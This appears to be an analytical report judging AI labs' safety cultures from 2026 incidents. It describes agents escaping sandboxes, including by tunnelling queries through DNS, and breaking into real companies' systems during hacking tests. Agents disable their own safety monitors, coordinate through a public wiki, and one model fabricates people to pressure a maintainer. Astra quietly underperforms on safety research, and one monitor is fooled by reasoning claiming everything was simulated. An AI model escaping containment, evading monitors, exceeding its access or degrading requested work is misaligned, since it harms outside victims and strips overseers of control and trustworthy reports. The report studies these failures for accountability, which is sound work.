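On the critical reading, OpenAI chose the moment just after its worst incident to leave no single team with a view of every catastrophic risk. In July it had also moved its safety staff into the research division, and the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety staff would now take part in decisions about a model from the start. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product, as The Next Web reported.

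But people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and a specialist who sits with the engineers may notice a problem sooner. The arrangement was not new either. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described preparedness work as distributed across several teams.

A company preparing to go public, as OpenAI was, might reorganise in this way whatever its safety culture, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The turnover of leaders is slightly more informative. Scandinaro was the third head of Preparedness to leave the post in about two years. All three moved to other work at OpenAI, which makes it less likely that they left the post over a disagreement about safety, but a team whose head keeps changing may find it hard to stand up to the people who run launches.

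It would be more useful to know whether anyone still did the team's job. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the denial, that early evidence suggested its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. It had slowed development partly for that reason, so somebody was still applying the thresholds. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of customers (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026). An investigator would want to know who made each decision and what they had learned in between.

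### Three dismissals

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The dismissals could be much stronger evidence than a reorganisation, because a safety culture depends heavily on what happens to people who raise concerns.

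OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

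The former employees give a different account. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI accused Wang of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it.

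On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason, and to keep letting its researchers talk to outside experts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim to have acted "within the working norms of the time". They also wrote that they had coordinated with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders.

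OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the reply is hardly evidence.

OpenAI has not disclosed, possibly for legal reasons, what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment. Without these facts, the dismissals are consistent with either a company that punishes people for helping outside investigators or one with valuable secrets that enforces its rules even against well-known critics.

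The most useful missing fact is how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The case for retaliation would be strong if an engineer with no interest in safety policy had shared similar material with a supplier and received only a warning, but weak if the company had dismissed that engineer too. While still employed at OpenAI, Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say it. OpenAI had evidently tolerated some public criticism from him, but that criticism may also be why the company eventually dismissed him.

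Even justified dismissals could damage OpenAI's reporting culture. A researcher who has heard only that three colleagues broke a rule about information can't tell which conversations with METR are still safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them. The former employees asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside organisations. It will be easier to check whether OpenAI does this than to determine its motives.

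### People who leave and people who stay

Critics such as David Robinson, who resigned and published an essay, are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. People who leave and speak publicly tend to be unusually worried, to have fallen out with someone, or to be able to find other work. Those who stay may think the company is careful. They may also own shares whose value depends on its success, have careers in a small industry, or be bound by confidentiality agreements.

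Some evidence suggests that these pressures are real. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo had given up equity so he could criticise the company. Weeks later, several current employees signed an open letter about AI risks but withheld their names because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). Kokotajlo's sacrifice is a good reason to believe he meant what he said, but we can't infer from it how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

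Counting public critics is not a reliable way to judge a lab's safety culture. Suppose two labs, one with a sound safety culture and one with a poor one, each have 100 safety staff. At the sound lab, 10 think leaders neglect safety, and at the poor lab 50 do. If one in ten unhappy people speaks out, the sound lab will have one public critic and the poor lab five. But if staff at the poor lab have so much to lose by speaking out that only one unhappy person in 50 does it, each lab will have one.

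Exit rates would be better evidence if they came with a comparison. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI, but did not say how many such people had worked there. It also found that only three of ten substantive contributors to a December 2023 OpenAI post about safety grants were still at the company the following May. That gives a rate, but for a small group, and the writer may have chosen the post because so many of its contributors had left. Heidecke's departure is less distinctive because departures from other jobs at OpenAI were also common in 2026. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left that year, including the chief revenue officer.

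Suppose a lab's safety team has 60 people and loses 12 in a year, while the rest of the lab loses 15% of its staff. At that rate, the safety team would lose nine. If people leave independently, 12 or more would leave by chance about 18% of the time, so the difference means little. Chance would be a poor explanation for 18 departures, because it would produce that many or more only about 0.2% of the time.

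Safety headcount over several years would also help, if the lab counted the same jobs each time. A team that grows from 50 to 60 people while the company triples in size becomes a smaller share of the staff, and a merger like the one in July can change the count without changing anyone's work. Headcount doesn't measure power, so an investigator would also need to know who can stop a training run, how often they have done it, and whether it harmed their careers. An incident in September briefly showed outsiders how this works at OpenAI.

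### The escape of 20 September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced stronger containment and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. When its searches failed, it found it could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It hid questions to a public chatbot inside DNS requests. The agent asked for the capital of France, and after the chatbot answered correctly, it sent 18 more questions.

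OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones in its report, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes at length. No outside company appears to have been harmed, but the incident tested several of the changes that OpenAI had promised in August. The times below come from DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of the same report.

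| What OpenAI had promised | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes that keep agents off the internet | The agent got an answer from an outside chatbot at 09:50 |
| Monitoring of research work | An alert of the highest priority at 10:02, which a human reviewer acknowledged at 10:05 |
| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Staff stopped the run at 12:34 |
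| Clear rights to decide on stopping a run | The run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped |

The monitoring had improved a lot. The July alert had come six days after the attack ended, and this one took 12 minutes. The response was much less impressive. If the 30-minute rule was already in force and applied to this run, staff broke it by about two hours. OpenAI may not have finished introducing the rule, since less than a month earlier it had described most of its new procedures in the future tense. According to Bensinger, it had also told two members of Congress in early September that it was still developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

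Robinson cited this failure in his essay, and it is better evidence than the July incident of whether the lab learns from failures. When a lab fails for the first time, its staff may not have imagined the danger. That excuse is weaker after the lab has investigated, published a plan and announced improvements, especially if the second failure closely resembles the first.

The July and September incidents are fairly similar. In July, agents got out through a package server, which the sandbox needed and which had a connection to the outside. In September, the same was true of the DNS service. A narrow lesson from July would be to repair the package server, while a broader one would be to list and test every sandbox service that can reach the internet. OpenAI may have started checking those services and not yet got to DNS, but it wrote that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach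 the live internet at all.

The company's staff also seem to have misread some earlier alerts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, says that OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS. In some cases, the company had treated the attempt as a failure because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the sandbox. Something similar happened on 27 June, when on-call staff correctly traced an alert but let the run continue.

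OpenAI's next steps were more reassuring. It stopped training, evaluation and most other use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further, and it abandoned the model involved. It also blocked this kind of access at two independent layers, each sufficient on its own, and published its report within five days. Two weeks later, though, agents working on internal coding jobs switched off or removed their own safety monitors, and OpenAI could not yet explain why, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

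### More incidents or more searching

In September, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents and told dozens of organisations that its agents had got around their security or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. Most of these events were old, so the disclosures did not by themselves show that OpenAI was getting worse. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the escape of 20 September was the first incident OpenAI had reported that happened after 20 July.

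The disclosures came close together because OpenAI was searching through months of records. In one case, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out during its review on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It also published six reports of other misbehaviour in September. The discovery dates given in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* range from 25 May to 9 August. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI warned against treating these reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

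A lab with 40 incidents in its logs will find about four if it thoroughly searches a tenth of the logs, about 36 if it searches nine tenths, and none if it never looks. So a rising count of disclosures may be a good sign, because the lab may be searching more thoroughly. It is also better to sort incidents by when they happened than by when the public heard about them.

Sorted that way, OpenAI's record improved sharply after July. Part of the improvement may not be real, because the company paused training for two of those weeks and had less time to examine recent logs. Transluce, an independent research firm, also found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not confirmed or denied this when Kahn wrote.

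The time between finding a problem and telling the people affected is better evidence of conduct than the count is. OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days after finding the problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been slower than it would have liked and blamed the volume of logs, which run to petabytes. That volume explains slow discovery much better than a month's delay in disclosure.

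### Astra's work on safety research

On 4 November, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on safety research without telling its users. Researchers had complained that it added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and described obstacles that didn't exist. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese summary, says one project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched models.

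OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different names and comments, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. With instructions to be careful, the gap grew by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety work, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

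This finding is about Astra's reluctance, not the staff's, but how people handled it is evidence about the company's culture. Researchers noticed something odd and reported it, and colleagues designed a careful test. The company then published an embarrassing result that no victim had forced it to disclose. That is how a reporting culture and a learning culture ought to work. However, researchers first noticed the behaviour on 20 August, two weeks before Astra's release. They may have had only scattered complaints by then, but it would be useful to know whether the people who approved the release had heard them.

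The report also exposed a limit of the August fixes, which included OpenAI's promise to monitor its models' written reasoning throughout training and testing. OpenAI could keep that promise in full and still miss misbehaviour like Astra's. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, in most of the sessions where Astra did poor work, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and the monitors did not flag it.

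### Good conduct under scrutiny

All of this happened while OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. It was preparing to sell shares, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over other matters, and on 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter complaining about the limits OpenAI had placed on the outside investigation. If safety culture means how people treat danger when nobody is checking, OpenAI's conduct during these months is weak evidence of it.

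OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that internal tests had found the model worse than its predecessor at staying within users' limits and at explaining honestly what it had done. Cancelling a launch is expensive, and this time the company acted on a test result instead of waiting for an accident, which Robinson said it had failed to do.

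How much credit the cancellation deserves depends on how likely a careless lab would have been to cancel too. Suppose that in an ordinary year, 70% of labs with a sound culture and 20% of labs with a poor one would cancel such a release. The likelihood ratio is 0.29, which lowers the estimated probability of a poor culture from the earlier example's 54% to 25%. With senators and investors watching, the figures might be 95% and 80%. The ratio would then be 0.84, and the estimate would fall only to about 50%.

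Scrutiny makes a failure stronger evidence of how a lab usually behaves. A lab that takes two and a half hours to stop an escaped agent while the whole industry is watching probably wouldn't have been faster under less scrutiny, unless confusion over its new procedures caused the delay.

Conduct from before July avoids the problem, because nobody at OpenAI expected outsiders to examine it. From 24 May, its agents used a public wiki to exchange messages. The news site SiliconANGLE reports that on 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began to browse the wiki as a person would, and the agents' editing stopped the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI had found out and stopped it. The company did not disclose the episode until outsiders had reported it. It explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research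 question" to write up in publications. If so, the people who dealt with the wiki in June may have considered it an interesting result and seen no reason to warn the security team or the wiki's owner.

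## Did other labs have similar incidents, and what does that change?

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Similar cases soon emerged at Meta and at a British government institute. These incidents make OpenAI look less unusual, but several trace back to one supplier, so there were fewer separate failures than the number of organizations suggests.

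### What the searches found

Anthropic began its review on 23 July. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI labs, supplied the test environments, and a misconfiguration in them left the models connected to the internet.

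In the incident with the worst effects, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

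The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

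That result is fairly reassuring, though models are imperfect reviewers of other models. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also attacked a real website from one of Irregular's environments. Meta confirmed a break-in the next day, after *The Information* had reported it. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* reports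 that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a separate incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that staff ran 122 times with seven models, which they deliberately gave internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

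### Several labs, one supplier

Irregular objects to counting its customers' disclosures separately. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue that a customer first disclosed on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's post. Irregular's engineers had made up a company name for a test without noticing that it matched an obscure real domain, and models from several labs then attacked that domain.

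If Irregular is right, the list of affected labs should count for much less. The invented rates used earlier were one serious incident a decade at a lab with a sound culture and three at a lab with a poor one. At those rates, the chance that three particular labs all have an incident in the same year is about 1 in 1,160 if all three are sound and 1 in 57 if all three are poor. Treating Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as three independent cases would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of a poor culture at all of them. But if one faulty environment exposed all three, there was only one accident, the ratio is closer to 2.7, and part of even that evidence concerns Irregular rather than the labs.

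However, Irregular's account may make the fault sound narrower than it was. Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and the unlucky name explains only one incident. All three involved the open connection, which would have been simple to check for before each test. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked.

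Counting test environments is more accurate than counting labs, and three environments failed: OpenAI's own, Irregular's and AISI's. In all three, the people in charge had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop a run before it reached outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so its staff caught the incident through general security monitoring. Three separate groups had made much the same arrangements, which is reasonable evidence of a shared practice.

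AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. David Robinson criticised OpenAI for a very similar mistake, keeping a way of working that suited weaker systems after the systems had improved. AISI has no models to sell, so its case shows that people can make this mistake without the pressure of a product launch. That makes the July attack weaker evidence that OpenAI was rushing to ship, although it doesn't affect the separate evidence of what OpenAI's executives told their staff.

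Commercial pressure may still reach testers indirectly. Irregular says it typically has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to check every connection or read many transcripts. If the labs' launch dates set those deadlines, the whole industry has this problem, and a single lab could only partly solve it by choosing a better supplier.

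Similar incidents elsewhere weaken the claim that OpenAI is *unusually* careless, because they suggest that well-run labs have such incidents more often than expected. Suppose that among labs that run hacking tests, 40% of those with a sound culture and 70% of those with a poor one have an incident in a given year. The likelihood ratio is then 1.75, and an incident raises the estimated probability of a poor culture from 30% to 43%, not 54%. But the claim that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate does not depend on whether other labs' precautions were better.

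### What still separates the cases

The incidents differ in how long they went unnoticed, who noticed them and whether anyone had seen warning signs.

| Incident | How models reached the internet | Time before the testing organisation knew | Who noticed | Known earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | By exploiting a software flaw | 11 days after the first break-in | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Several, from late May |
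| Anthropic's four incidents | Through a connection left open | About seven months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | None disclosed |
| Meta | Through a connection left open | Not disclosed | Irregular | None disclosed |
| AISI | With permission | Three days at most | AISI's security team | None disclosed |

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer than OpenAI's. This suggests that nobody was looking, but it does not make the incidents stronger evidence of bad priorities. OpenAI's staff let a run continue in June and restarted the tests in July, both times after seeing signs of trouble. An investigator can ask what they weighed when they made those decisions. No comparable decisions have come to light at Anthropic.

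Evidence of earlier warnings at Anthropic or Meta could still exist. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anomalous activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. He wrote that the company's first reply had not addressed this question. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta similar questions, including when it first detected the activity and whether its models had ever got out before. OpenAI looks worse on warnings partly because it published a timeline that included them.

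Anthropic drew its own contrasts with OpenAI in July, and some have held up better than others. It pointed out that its own review had uncovered the incidents, which is true, but the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the incidents were months old. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's systems would otherwise have caught them. Anthropic also stressed that its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. This may reflect well on Claude, but it reflects less well on the people who set up the test, since an open connection is much easier to find in advance than an unknown flaw.

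Anthropic has since withdrawn its claim that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It had also set its newest model apart because that model stopped after identifying its target as real. But when researchers re-ran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic responded quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day the review began, identified the first three incidents the next day, and on 27 July notified the victims it could reach. It later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it takes effect. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each task is solvable. All this happened under scrutiny,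 as did OpenAI's conduct after July.

An earlier decision is better evidence about Anthropic's priorities. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Nobody outside was demanding this, and it must have been expensive. (Anthropic first described it in detail on 31 August, when it had every reason to mention it, but a reassignment on that scale would be hard to invent.)

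In the same month, a Claude model broke into a real company from a test environment that nobody had checked. Anthropic wrote that the effort had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Someone judging by the April incident alone would have concluded that Anthropic neglected security, at a time when it was putting security ahead of its products. The incident is better evidence of where people thought the danger was than of the company's priorities.

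Some habits look similar at the two companies. During the spring, Anthropic's automated tools flagged faulty training environments, such as ones that rewarded cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. OpenAI's software also worked on 27 June, but someone explained its alert away. If investigators found the same thing at a third lab, the most likely cause would be something the labs share, such as too many alerts for people to take each one seriously.

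### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI, a government safety institute, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Ranking the two by these published figures would make AISI look nearly 2,000 times worse at containing models than Anthropic.

Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems, while AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, including failed ones. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from these actions, and by Anthropic's definition AISI might have had no incidents. The test conditions also differed. AISI's runs all had internet access and involved a very hard challenge, and some prompts wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed. Anthropic's total covered the hacking runs in which it believed, at the time of its first search, that Claude could have reached the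 internet. If it used its second search instead, the rate would be 7 runs in 481 million transcripts, about one in 69 million, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

AISI's data allow a fairer comparison, because two labs' models attempted the same challenge under similar conditions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But this compares particular models, and the runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

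Differences in how hard people look for incidents distort the counts most. In May 2026, METR published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which AI agents had acted clearly against their users' intentions. Many, such as cheating on a task, were far milder than a break-in. Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

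Ranking labs by the number of cases in their public documents would reward labs for saying little. METR collected 24 public cases for an exercise that included Google and Meta, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but none came from either company's documents. Anthropic's documents supplied seven times as many as OpenAI's. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. Its own 18 cases were not a complete count either, because it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and chose the most interesting.

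METR published the collection about two months before the Hugging Face attack, so it shows what labs could have known beforehand. Agents that overstepped their instructions and tried to hide it were already a documented problem at more than one company. METR also judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This makes it harder for any lab to argue that monitoring its internal tests had seemed unnecessary.

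Good teams can have high recorded error rates, and the best-known demonstration comes from hospitals. In a study published in 1996, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight units, using a questionnaire to measure how staff rated their unit and its nurse manager. Units with higher ratings had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected well-led units whose staff worked well together to make fewer mistakes. The best-rated appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst-rated, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

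Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to interview and observe staff in all eight units, without telling him her results or hypotheses. In some units, nurses regarded mistakes as normal and worth documenting, while in others they had learned to keep quiet. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who had made an error and "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises Edmondson's conclusion that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

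Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors had gone undetected, so the study doesn't establish that better teams generally have more detected errors. It does show that ranking teams by detected errors can put the worse ones first. At AI labs, the number of detected incidents depends heavily on whether anyone searches the logs, as well as on whether people speak up. Anthropic's count rose from zero to three and then four between July and September because it looked twice, although all four incidents had happened by July.

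Edmondson also told *Harvard Magazine* that the effect belonged to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not to "organizational culture". It differed between wards of the same hospital. This makes it harder to infer a lab's culture from how openly it handled one incident. The researchers who search old transcripts may be candid about what they find, while another team in the same building never looks. Anthropic had such a gap in a part of the company unrelated to hacking tests.

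### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms contractors use to rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired these contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

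The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so potential reviewers received no record of suspicious requests.

A one-day lapse would have shown only that a safeguard failed, but an eleven-month lapse is also evidence about the company's checks. Suppose that routine checks at a lab have a 50% chance each month of finding such a gap. The gap would then last eleven months in only about one case in 2,000. If the monthly chance is 10%, it would last that long in 31% of cases. The length of the lapse is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's checks on these platforms were weak or absent. It is not evidence of eleven separate failures, because with the logging off, anyone who relied on the logs would have missed the problem in the same way every month.

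The length also gave staff specific chances to notice. The best documented came in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report. Anthropic had to list the ways its models might cause harm, and it did not consider the contractor platforms. It has since revised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". An omission from a list compiled carefully for publication is better evidence of a shared assumption than a wrong setting is. The staff who compiled the list seem to have thought the danger would come from customers, not from people helping to train the models.

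The incident at Anthropic differs from the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, where people got used to warning signs. As far as anyone has disclosed, there were no such signs at Anthropic. If managers had known about the fault and left it alone for a single week, that would tell us more about how the company weighs safety against other goals than the eleven months in which nobody noticed it.

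A second failure on the same platforms is stronger evidence of carelessness there. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Both failures might come from the same lack of attention to contractors, so they should not count as two independent signs of a poor culture across the company.

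The lapse seems to have done little harm. Anthropic had a model review everything the contractors and its own staff had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the checks would have been just as weak if one of the 50,000 contractors had been a terrorist.

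Anthropic disclosed the lapse without being forced to by a victim or journalist, so its disclosure is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lapse this long happens at 10% of labs with a sound culture and 40% of labs with a poor one, and that 60% of the sound labs and 20% of the poor ones would disclose it. A lapse that the lab itself discloses would then have a likelihood ratio of (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6), or about 1.3, and would raise the estimated probability of a poor culture from 30% to only 36%. If the lab had kept quiet and a journalist had exposed the same lapse, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to 77%.

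Labs still choose what to disclose about themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages to review a draft of the risk report, and published its criticisms. One was that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, although it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic also published a passage revealing that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the company's overall rating for the risk from misaligned models. Publishing such criticism is unusual, but Anthropic still decided what the reviewer could see and what the public could read. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

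## Has reading culture from one accident worked in other industries?

After a major accident in transport or energy, an official inquiry can often demand internal documents and question staff under oath, whereas AI labs mostly decide for themselves what outsiders may see after an incident. Some inquiries have used this material to draw convincing conclusions about culture, especially where it covered decisions people made long before the accident. But researchers have rarely checked such conclusions against a separate measure of culture, and in two cases where they did, the results did not match.

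### What an inquiry can uncover

Andrew Hopkins, in *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety*, describes three ways to study how an organisation's culture affects safety. Researchers can survey staff about their perceptions, which is by far the most common method. They can join the organisation and watch what people do. Or they can use the extensive evidence that inquiries collect after major accidents, as Hopkins has done.

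The third method has the advantage that much of its evidence comes from people who weren't trying to describe themselves. In a survey, a maintenance manager might say that safety always comes first. An inquiry may have the email in which the same manager postponed a repair, an engineer's objection, and sworn explanations from both. The manager didn't expect a researcher to read that email.

Accident specialists make similar claims. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that an investigation gives "a view into an organization that is normally not possible". French and Steel (2017) draw on their experience at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch to explain why in *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*. An auditor mostly checks whether staff follow the company's system, while an investigator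 can ask whether the system was any good. Investigators can follow a chain of causes from the factory floor to the boardroom and ask questions that nobody inside felt entitled to ask. People are also often more willing to cooperate just after an accident.

### *Columbia* and the claim of a pattern

The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is probably the best-known attempt to infer an organisation's culture from one accident. In January 2003, 81 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and damaged its heat protection. Staff saw the strike on launch videos the next day. According to AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide for chemical engineers, nobody could convince the programme's managers that the strike was a hazard, and NASA made no formal effort to check the shuttle for damage. Sixteen days after launch, *Columbia*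 broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August. It blamed the accident as much on a "broken safety culture" as on the foam (ISHN, *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture*, 2003). It found that NASA had relied on past success instead of testing why its equipment was not working as it should. Barriers within the organisation kept safety information from reaching the people who needed it and discouraged disagreement. The parts of the programme were badly coordinated, and an informal chain of command had developed outside the official one.

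Much of the evidence came from the flight itself. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit but got none. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* reproduces a message telling the crew that experts had no concern about damage and that "We have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights." That sentence is unusually good evidence of reliance on past success, because the sender gave the earlier flights as a reason not to worry.

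One message could still be one person's mistake, so the board also looked at history. The shuttle's designers had not meant foam to hit it, but foam strikes kept happening without causing a disaster. Human Factors 101 notes that people discussed debris strikes before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and again during the investigation into that accident. The board found few differences between the organisational causes of the two losses. Both followed the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan had described in her study of *Challenger*.

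The comparison was important because NASA had changed so much between the two accidents. French and Steel list some of the changes, including a new safety office, an independent panel on flight safety and better reviews before launches. Seventeen years later, many of the people were different and so was the faulty part, but the reasoning was much the same. This makes it less likely that either accident was caused by just a few careless managers. The similar decisions people made before each accident are evidence of a lasting habit. The two losses alone would be weak evidence, since spaceflight is dangerous.

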